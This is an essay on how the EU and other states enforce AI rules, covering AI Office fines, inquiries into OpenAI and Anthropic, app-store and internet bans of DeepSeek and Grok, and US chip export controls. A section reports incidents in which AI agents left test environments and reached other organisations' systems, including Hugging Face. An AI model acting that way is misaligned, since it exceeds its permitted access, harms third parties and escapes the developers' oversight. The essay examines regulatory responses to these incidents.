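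Fines take longer because the Commission first sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and the provider's outside lawyers and experts can see the Commission's file. The Commission has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and time during which a court is hearing a challenge does not count.

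The July amendment gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a developer builds on its own model. Its inspectors can enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and it can impose a penalty for each day of non-compliance. The amendment did not change the enforcement chapter for the models themselves. The AI Office may therefore find it easier to obtain documents about a chatbot than about the underlying model.

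This work requires people with rare skills. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amendment promises the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the Commission. The Commission has also opened confidential channels through which whistleblowers and businesses that build on a developer's model could provide information that the developer left out.

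### The largest fine and the value of the market

A fine on a model provider can reach 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The 7 percent maximum reported in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) applies to banned practices, such as harmful manipulation, and not to the duties on models.

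The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, Fortune reported in December. Three percent of that is $1.5 billion. If the Commission decided a case in 2027, the maximum fine would be somewhat lower because it would be based on OpenAI's actual 2026 revenue. The Next Web reported in November that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, so the full-year total will probably be less than $40 billion and the maximum fine less than $1.2 billion.

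Losing the EU market could cost much more. Let *R* be the company's yearly revenue, *s* the share of it that comes from the EU, and *m* the fraction left after the cost of serving customers. The company would lose *m* × *s* × *R* every year, while the fine is at most 0.03 × *R*. One year without the market is therefore worse than the largest possible fine if

*m* × *s* > 0.03

If half of revenue remains after the cost of serving customers, the EU share has to be above 6 percent. The table uses the $50 billion rate, assumed EU shares, and the same assumed margin of one half. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

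| EU share of revenue | Revenue lost per year | Margin lost per year | Margin lost as a multiple of a 1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 percent | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 percent | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |

OpenAI's loss would be smaller than the table shows if it could sell the freed computing capacity elsewhere, but larger over a longer period, because the exclusion would continue and European customers would get used to a rival's model. On balance, exclusion seems much more frightening than a fine for any developer with substantial European business.

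A fine is a more credible threat than exclusion because it does the EU almost no direct harm. But if OpenAI thought the chance of a $1.2 billion fine was 10 percent, the expected cost would be $120 million, less than one day's revenue at the November rate.

Daily penalties for AI systems are capped at 5 percent of average daily turnover. For OpenAI, at the same rate of revenue, that would be about $7 million a day, and the penalties would take about seven months to reach $1.5 billion.

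### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first serious case arose shortly before its enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the systems of three organisations during tests.

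Officials said on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, that both companies had told the Commission privately before they went public. Reuters quoted one official as saying that the companies would send more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The Commission requested information from companies on 29 August, in two batches. One batch covered the security of models, independent testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission would not name the recipients. Its spokesman said on 1 September only that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

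Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, named the two companies in an interview on 9 October, reported in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. That makes it harder to argue that the Commission singled out Americans, although the questions about agents reaching other organisations' systems were mainly for American companies. Virkkunen convened the scientific panel the same day and, according to Punto Informatico, told it of incidents involving Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, as well as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

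The August requests had asked how companies test and monitor their models in general. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. It wanted to know how many there had been, which models had caused them and which had taken place in Europe. (Bloomberg places the Commission's questions about the incidents in October, but the November date comes from Virkkunen herself.)

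Virkkunen's explanation for the second round, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), suggests that the reporting duty leaves gaps. She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and a penalty for withholding information cannot make a company report an incident it has missed.

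The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 5 December it had announced no proceedings.

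Some reports had already described the October stage as an investigation, but the binding requests were legally distinct from proceedings, which the Commission opens separately with a view to a possible fine. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement. It could close the case for lack of grounds, and later reopen it if it had relied on incomplete or misleading information.

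### Whether the Act covers testing

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic may depend more on whether the Act applied at the time than on what the agents did. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that exist only for scientific research.

The companies' natural argument is that the Act did not apply because these were tests. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, supports this with a second provision, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research or prototyping before market release. On this reading, both provisions exclude a model still in the laboratory, and Article 55 does not apply until the provider offers the model in the EU.

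The Commission reads the Act differently. An official told Punto Informatico that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Article 2(8) gives this some support, because its exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the conditions are difficult to describe as simulated once an agent is acting on another organisation's computers.

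The Act's wording makes this difficult for the Commission, though. It defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial better than an accident. The Act's clause on models applies when a model is placed on the market. A model whose agents reach a European server has had an effect in Europe, but nobody has offered it to a European customer. The official's test of effects looks more like the clause on the output of AI systems, which does not mention models.

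The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a narrower theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, so the Commission would not be regulating the test itself. Article 55 covers systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so a provider that sells a model in Europe would have to show that it had assessed the risks of building and testing it. The duty to notify the Commission also begins when a provider knows that its model will reach the threshold, which can be before release. This weakens the argument that nothing in the chapter applies until the first sale.

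This is the better argument, at least for models that were already on sale in the EU or that the companies later put on sale there. The exemption seems to apply as written to a model that stays inside the company. Much of the case could therefore depend on the answer to the Commission's question about which models caused the incidents. If the Commission's theory fails for unreleased models, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house for months and have very few obligations to the Commission while it does.

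The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August 2026. Their duties already applied in July, but the provision on fines did not take effect until that date. The Commission would probably answer that a poor risk assessment is a continuing failure, which lasted beyond 2 August unless the company corrected it. The defence would not cover a false or incomplete reply to the Commission's autumn questions, which came after the provision took effect.

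OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice, which contains more detailed commitments on risk assessment and incident reports than the Act does. Breaking those commitments would give the Commission useful evidence, but it can fine a company only for breaching the Act or failing to comply with its formal requests, so the Act would still have to apply.

### What the EU has obtained so far

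The EU has obtained information through private warnings in July, incident reports, and replies to two rounds of questions in the autumn. The companies gave the July warnings before the Commission could punish them for staying silent, although they knew it soon could. The later questions were binding, and both companies answered them.

The threat of a fine is more effective when complying costs less. Suppose that answering a request takes $5 million in lawyers' and engineers' time. With a maximum fine of $1.2 billion for ignoring it, a developer should answer even if it thinks the chance of that fine is only half a percent. If the Commission instead ordered a delay in testing or release that would cost $1 billion, the same threat would be enough only if the developer thought the fine was more than 83 percent likely, or if it also feared losing the EU market.

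There is much less evidence that the two companies have changed their conduct. The Commission has asked how they revised their risk assessments after the incidents, but it has imposed no fine. The spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg implies that the Commission had only requested information in these cases and had not used its powers to evaluate a model or require a fix. Any improvement in the companies' testing since July would also be hard to attribute to the Commission, because both had strong reasons of their own to keep their agents out of other organisations' systems and, as Virkkunen noted, several American states were investigating too.

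The duties may have had some earlier, less visible effect. The companies that signed the code agreed to write down how they assess severe risks and to let outsiders test their models, and the AI Office has spent more than a year discussing those practices with them. Some of these companies did much of this before the code existed, so the Act's contribution is uncertain. Virkkunen's complaint about missing information suggests that the reporting, at least, was not working well by November.

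If the Commission opens proceedings, they seem more likely to end in binding commitments than in a very large fine. The companies could promise to isolate their tests more strictly and report faster, at a modest cost and without conceding that the Act covers unreleased models. The Commission would avoid a long court case on that question and reduce the risk of American retaliation. It could reopen proceedings if a company broke its promises, but it would need better information than it had in November to detect the breach.

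## Enforcement through deployers, app stores and internet providers

The Commission can threaten OpenAI and Anthropic with fines because both companies have customers, staff and money in Europe. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU and offers its chatbot for free. In 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek was illegally sending German users' data to China. She had no way to enforce a fine in China, so she did not impose one, as Matussek reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. Instead, she wrote to Apple and Google, whose app stores offered the chatbot to Germans.

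A state with little power over a developer usually has some power over a business or public body between the developer and its users, such as an app store, an internet provider, a bank that has built the model into its services, or a ministry that buys it.

### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Most accounts of regulation describe a regulator that makes a rule and a target that must follow it. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary between them. In this regulator–intermediary–target model, the intermediary may monitor the target, help it comply, give the regulator expertise and feedback, or assure the public that the target is behaving properly.

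*Introducing regulatory intermediaries* describes intermediaries as bringing capabilities, authority and legitimacy of their own. In AI, the most obvious capability is control over access. Apple can remove an app from its German store without the developer's consent. Some intermediaries also have information. For example, a hospital that uses a model every day will notice mistakes that the developer's tests missed. Others, such as security auditing firms, have expertise that a small regulator could not afford to hire.

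Intermediaries also have their own goals, and it matters who selects them, as Abbott and colleagues stress in *Enriching the RIT framework*. An auditor paid by the developer may be lenient, and so may the EU's authorised representatives. A company that depends on a model has a reason not to report the model's failures if a report might lead the regulator to ban it. An app store may remove too many apps if the law punishes it only for leaving illegal ones up, or too few if it faces no punishment.

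Enforcement through an intermediary therefore has to pass two tests. Let *r* be the chance that the state punishes an intermediary for ignoring an order, *P* the penalty, and *M* what the intermediary loses by obeying. It obeys if

*r* × *P* > *M*

The developer then decides whether to change its conduct to get the block lifted. Most blocks are incomplete, so let *a* be the fraction of the full market loss *L* that this one causes. With *C* again as the cost of complying, the developer complies if

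*a* × *L* > *C*

In the invented example used earlier, the developer would lose $400 million from a full ban and pay $120 million to comply. Suppose half its users come through app stores, and half of those move to its website when the app disappears. If the state orders only the app stores to remove the app, the developer loses a quarter of $400 million, or $100 million. That is less than the cost of complying, so it refuses. If the state also orders internet providers to block the website, and only a fifth of all users get around the blocks, the developer loses $320 million by refusing, so it complies.

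The method appeals to states mainly because the first test does not depend on the developer having an office, revenue or assets in the country. A state can still fail this test by sending an intermediary a request without a penalty for noncompliance, because *r* is then zero and even a small *M* gives the intermediary enough reason to refuse.

### Who has duties in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions is the best available guide to how widely governments rely on intermediaries. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for rules on general-purpose AI in laws, guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills. They accepted only original texts, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. AI models helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher then compared each one with the source.

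They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, of which 85 (22 percent) were binding. They also recorded 205 gaps, meaning topics where a completed search found no rule. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18. Ten jurisdictions had none of their own, though EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

The paper's headline count is sixteen jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas, but its conclusion gives fifteen. Germany may account for the difference, because it has provisions in more than two areas only if EU law counts. Both totals include Chile because of a bill that has not passed.

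South Korea is at least a partial exception to the other finding, that no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. Article 30 of its AI law requires companies to endeavour to get high-impact AI certified before they offer it, and the paper's section on evaluation lists this as a binding duty that extends to the company that built the model. The finding may omit it because a duty to try is weak.

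Many provisions mention developers. Among provisions on evaluation, 43 apply to deployers (organisations that put a model to use) and 40 to providers. Nearly half of the provisions on risk assessment apply to public authorities. Binding law focuses much more clearly on parties other than developers. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in its Online Safety Act and a 2026 crime statute, and none applies to the provider of a general-purpose model. Brazil's binding rules include one for courts that use AI and another for people who distribute synthetic election material. In India, an online platform that breaks the 2026 rules on AI-generated content can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post.

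Financial supervisors can influence AI developers through the banks they license, even without a statute. In guidance issued in 2026, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates said it expects licensed institutions to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not formally law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Banks therefore have to get evidence from the developer or choose another supplier. One bank may be too small a customer to get a frontier developer's attention, but the developer has more reason to prepare a standard answer when every licensed bank asks the same question.

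Government purchasing provides similar leverage. Under Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI, suppliers complete check sheets, and officials verify a system before release and again after a major model update. The guideline applies only to companies that sell to the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance generally understand it to mean "obey", so counting only binding provisions probably understates the pressure on suppliers in Japan.

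These routes rely on existing rules, which limits what they can cover. For example, a duty to report data breaches does not apply when a model fails without exposing personal data. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in sector-specific rules, of which 25 applied to providers. Only four of those required anyone to evaluate the model itself, and none of the four was enforceable. Each intermediary also sees only its own use of a model, and no jurisdiction in the sample had a body responsible for combining reports across developers and users. If the same fault caused minor trouble at forty banks, the supervisor might receive forty reports without anyone telling the developer's other customers.

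### Bans and suspensions

National bans are easier to study than duties on deployers, which mostly produce paperwork that outsiders never see. Bans have specific dates, and the developer's response is usually public.

| Action | Who restricted access | Duration | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI | Four weeks | Privacy notice, objection form, age check |
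| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | The order left this to DeepSeek | No end date | DeepSeek denied that EU law applied |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | App stores, with DeepSeek's agreement | Ten weeks | Privacy policy, user choices, one data transfer |
| Berlin, DeepSeek, 2025 | Nobody, because Apple and Google refused | No block | Nothing in response to the commissioner |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Internet providers | Three weeks | Technical safeguards, limits on some features |
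| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Internet providers | 12 days | Safeguards that the regulator did not specify |

Italy did not need an intermediary to restrict ChatGPT, because OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. In December 2024, the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI contested the fine, which it said was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period concerned. That would put the revenue below €1 million, so Italian sales alone can't explain why OpenAI had accepted the authority's terms in 2023. OpenAI more likely accepted them because other European regulators were considering similar action.

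DeepSeek responded very differently to the same authority, the Garante. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked how the chatbot used personal data and gave the company 20 days to answer, according to Fortune's *Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2025). DeepSeek replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this reply wholly inadequate and the same day ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, as it announced in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

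By then DeepSeek's app was no longer in Italian app stores, but Italians could still use the website, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. Italy's data protection authority had directed its order at DeepSeek, not at internet providers, so closing the website depended on a company that had just denied being subject to the law. The order was definitive rather than temporary, as D'Ottavio explains in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*.

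Italy's competition authority demanded less and had more success. In January 2026 it closed a separate case after DeepSeek committed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot could produce false information.

South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek's cooperation within weeks. DeepSeek admitted it had not taken enough account of Korean law, appointed a local representative, and accepted the regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending this data in April, revised its privacy policy, and let Korean users refuse to have their data sent to companies in China and the United States. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

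South Korea may have done better than Italy partly because it asked for less. DeepSeek kept its existing Korean users during the suspension and knew what it had to fix to get new ones, whereas Italy ordered it to stop immediately. The suspension also did little damage, since anyone could still open the website, so *a* was small. It worked anyway, which suggests that *C* was small too, or that DeepSeek wanted to avoid a wider ban. Authorities in Taiwan and Australia were also acting against it at the time, as The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) noted.

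### Why Apple and Google refused

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (*Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025).

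The commissioner used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content and requires the platform to review the report and decide what to do. A platform can become liable if it ignores a notice about something clearly illegal, but the notice isn't an order to remove anything. Apple and Google could therefore disagree with her view of the law at fairly low risk.

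Apple and Google had grounds not to remove DeepSeek's app. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* calls the Article 16 route shaky and argues that the GDPR's chapter on data transfers does not apply to the case. European regulators' own guidance treats a transfer as one organisation passing data to another, whereas a person who types into DeepSeek's app gives the data to the company directly. The commissioner would answer that DeepSeek itself passes the data on to contractors in China. Apple and Google may also have worried that removing an app on one German state's legal opinion would invite similar notices from many other authorities.

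Both companies refused to block the app, according to the commissioner's annual report for 2025, the *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*. She planned to use the platforms' internal complaint procedure and said she might then go to an out-of-court dispute body, which cannot impose a binding settlement on a platform. She had avoided a fine because she could not enforce it in China, but the procedure she was left with could not compel the two companies either, even though both have large European businesses.

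### The blocking of Grok

Indonesia and Malaysia gave internet providers no such choice when they blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026. People were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to xAI and to X, Musk's social network, and judged the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). They were the first countries to do so, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

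Malaysia also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings. It lifted the block on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The regulator said X had confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, but Channels TV noted that it did not say what they were.

Indonesia got more commitments in writing. X sent the communications minister a letter listing stronger technical protection, restricted access to some features, revised internal rules and an incident-handling procedure, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*. The ministry restored access after three weeks, said it would keep testing the safeguards itself, and reserved the right to block Grok again. Indonesia, which has no frontier developer, had in effect given itself a small inspection role, although it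 covered only a finished product and one kind of misuse.

It is harder to say how much of the change the blocks caused. X announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then British and Californian authorities were investigating too, and the European Commission opened its own case later that month. X might well have made most of the changes without the two blocks. The written commitment to Indonesia is easier to attribute to that country's block, because restoring access depended on the commitment.

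xAI also told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude pornographic content entirely, as reported in Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot*. A promise to change the product for one country suggests filters and account settings rather than a new model.

### Local representatives

Some governments require foreign developers to appoint a local intermediary. South Korea's AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, provides for a domestic agent similar to the EU's authorised representative. A foreign AI company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint one if it meets any of several thresholds. These include total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, and an average of one million Korean users a day over three months.

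The agent gives the science ministry the results of the company's safety measures and handles requests to confirm whether a product counts as "high-impact" AI. If the agent breaches these duties, the law treats the breach as the company's own. The safety measures apply to very few models. According to Schwab and colleagues, a model must have taken at least 10^26 operations to train, be state of the art, and meet a risk-severity test. A model trained with half that much computing is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but is not covered by the Korean safety measures.

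A company that fails to appoint an agent, or ignores an order to correct a breach, faces a fine of up to 30 million won, which is only 0.003 percent of the revenue threshold. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer that complies therefore does so for some other reason, such as its reputation or its prospects of selling to Korean companies.

An agent still gives the regulator someone in the country who can receive documents and answer questions in Korean. DeepSeek appointed a representative while the privacy regulator was investigating, and that person may have helped the two sides agree on terms in 2025. India puts more pressure on the individual. Since 2021 it has required large social media platforms to employ a compliance officer who lives in India and can be personally liable if the platform breaks the rules. This makes it harder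 for even a company with few local assets to refuse, but it does so by threatening an employee who may have no say over the product.

### Circumvention, copies and training

Blocks by internet providers are easy to get around. A provider commonly blocks a site by refusing to translate its name into a numerical address. A user can get the address from another lookup service, or use a virtual private network (VPN) to connect through another country. Grok also runs inside X, and because the traffic is encrypted, a provider can't easily block one feature of X without blocking the whole site. An imperfect block can still hurt a developer, since many people won't bother to get around it and businesses are reluctant to rely on a service their government has banned. It does less to stop determined abusers, who were Indonesia and Malaysia's main concern.

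Open-weight copies also limit what app bans can achieve. DeepSeek published the weights of its main model in January 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon soon offered it on their cloud services. A German company could run the model on servers in Frankfurt without sending anything to China, which would meet the Berlin commissioner's objection. But if a regulator objected to the model's answers, removing DeepSeek's app would not stop such a copy from giving them.

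When a model can be downloaded, duties on deployers work better than blocking access. A financial supervisor can require a bank to test a model whether the bank rents it from OpenAI or downloaded it from DeepSeek. The supervisor doesn't need the developer's cooperation, and a bank that runs its own copy can change the model's behaviour by training it further. People who run a copy at home have no supervisor, so these duties are least useful against the misuse that the Grok blocks were meant to stop.

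None of the six actions in the table is known to have made a developer retrain a model. OpenAI's objection form came closest, because it affected which data could go into future training. The other changes involved privacy notices, data flows, age checks and product features. An app store or internet provider controls whether people can get a product, and the developer can usually satisfy the regulator by changing that product in one country. To influence training through an intermediary, a government would probably need one that supplies something the developer needs for training.

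## Cutting off advanced chips

Advanced chips are the clearest example of something that developers need and a foreign government can withhold. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and the United States has legal authority over most of the companies that make the best ones. It has used that authority against Chinese developers since October 2022. Three years earlier, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had published their theory of weaponized interdependence, based mainly on banking and the internet.

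### How networks create points of control

Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponised interdependence* that economic networks become lopsided as they grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because a service with many users is more useful. The companies at the centre also learn faster because they deal with more customers. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and anyone who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave too.

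Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a New York rival was building. They wanted cheaper messages and did not intend to create a tool of state power. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977, and by 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

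A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The US Treasury did this after the attacks of September 2001, when it compelled SWIFT to hand over records of transfers. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which is the chokepoint effect. In 2012, for example, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

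The state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make its internet companies hand over foreigners' data, but had no suitable law for ordering them to cut off whole countries. The EU had SWIFT's headquarters on its territory but no counterpart to the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could act through SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously.

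Chips only partly fit the theory. Nvidia's position has some of the same causes as SWIFT's, because developers write programs for its CUDA software partly because everyone else does. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. But SWIFT handles a payment message every time a bank sends one, whereas a chip leaves the supplier once. American officials can't readily see who is using the chip a year later, so chips give them much more power to deny access (a chokepoint) than to monitor use (a panopticon).

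### Why using a hub can weaken it

A state that cuts off one target gives every other potential target a reason to prepare, as Farrell and Newman themselves said. They thought the initial American decision to exclude the Chinese company ZTE from global supply chains had made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. They were more worried about American allies, which were better placed than China or Russia to set up alternative hubs. On a Cato Institute podcast, the political scientist Miles Evers argued that economic coercion drives away potential allies and business, which helps China innovate and gain trade despite American sanctions.

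This creates a trade-off over time. Let *G* be what a state gains by cutting a target off now, *V* the yearly value of being able to threaten it, and *n* the number of years by which the cut-off shortens the hub's useful life. Cutting the target off is worthwhile if

*G* > *n* × *V*

As a hypothetical example, if the threat of a ban is worth $2 billion a year to a state and imposing the ban brings rival supply forward by five years, the ban must gain the state more than $10 billion to be worthwhile.

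Farrell thinks the Biden administration bet on a very large *G*. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a 2025 post on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, draws on interviews in which former officials described a belief that AI could soon give one country major military and economic advantages. If an American system could soon improve itself and speed up every other technology, losing leverage over China would hardly matter.

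Farrell doubted this, partly because he did not think artificial general intelligence was close and partly because he thought future technologies were harder to control than officials supposed. The rapid improvement of models since then has made the first reason much less convincing. The second has held up better, since Chinese developers are still only about half a year behind.

Others doubt how far the theory of weaponized interdependence explains results. Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020) defined the concept as a network position that gives a bargaining advantage, but a target can still refuse to bargain. Drezner's essay *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence* argued that Washington exaggerates the national security threat from interdependence.

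*Technology and Economic Statecraft* objects more narrowly that the theory doesn't fully explain how well hubs withstand attempts to replace them. Platforms with network effects should be very hard to displace, but other kinds of suppliers may not be.

A chokepoint can also restrict one use of a product more than another. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's best chip of 2026, if the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. The two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more when a trained model is answering users. On these figures, American controls should hurt a Chinese developer more in training than in serving customers, although Nvidia's better software probably gives its chip a further advantage in both.

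### How American rules reach a Chinese developer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It classifies chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Since October 2023, exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China has generally required a licence. Some less powerful chips also need one if their performance is high relative to their area.

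The 2022 version of the rule had also depended on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia slowed that exchange and sold the modified chip in China as the H800, on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The 2023 revision removed this workaround.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, where American export law would not normally apply. Under the foreign direct product rule, however, BIS claims authority over certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that makes them depends on equipment that is. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American design software and machines. So if a Chinese buyer orders a chip above the threshold from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, the sale needs an American licence even if the chip never enters the United States.

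TSMC complies with the US export rule because it needs American equipment and customers, and because any one Chinese buyer is a small part of its business. The US government used an earlier version of the rule against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company.

A Chinese developer could still have bought chips through a subsidiary in a country without restrictions, so since 17 November 2023 BIS has also considered where the buyer is headquartered. A company needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, for example, needs a licence that a Malaysian bank doesn't.

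### From the January policy to the May guidance

Until January 2026 BIS reviewed applications to sell these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse. From 15 January it agreed to consider applications for some of the chips case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A chip qualifies for this review if its processing score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X.

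| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Direct export to China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4,000 | Made in China |

The applicant must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and that the total processing power of the product's shipments to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. President Trump also imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on the way to foreign customers. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the country, where the government can tax it, to qualify.

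BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A developer in Beijing could therefore apply for H200 chips with some hope of success, while BIS would probably refuse them to its subsidiary in Singapore. The difference is odd if officials only want to limit Chinese computing power, but it makes more sense if they also want revenue and information from each sale.

The rules for subsidiaries had meanwhile become unclear. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration moved part of the headquarters requirement into a new worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but it never formally repealed it. Exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

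A year later, BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) that the requirement had applied throughout, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Data-centre operators otherwise complying with the law could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advised exporters to investigate who ultimately owns each customer and to consider reporting their own past violations. That advice and the allowance for chips already in use suggest that some sales had gone ahead during the year of uncertainty.

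Whether the guidance applies depends on who buys the chips. If a Malaysian company owns them and rents them to a Chinese developer, the headquarters test does not cover the purchase. BIS tried to narrow this gap with a separate rule in November 2026.

### What the controls have done to Chinese computing power

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

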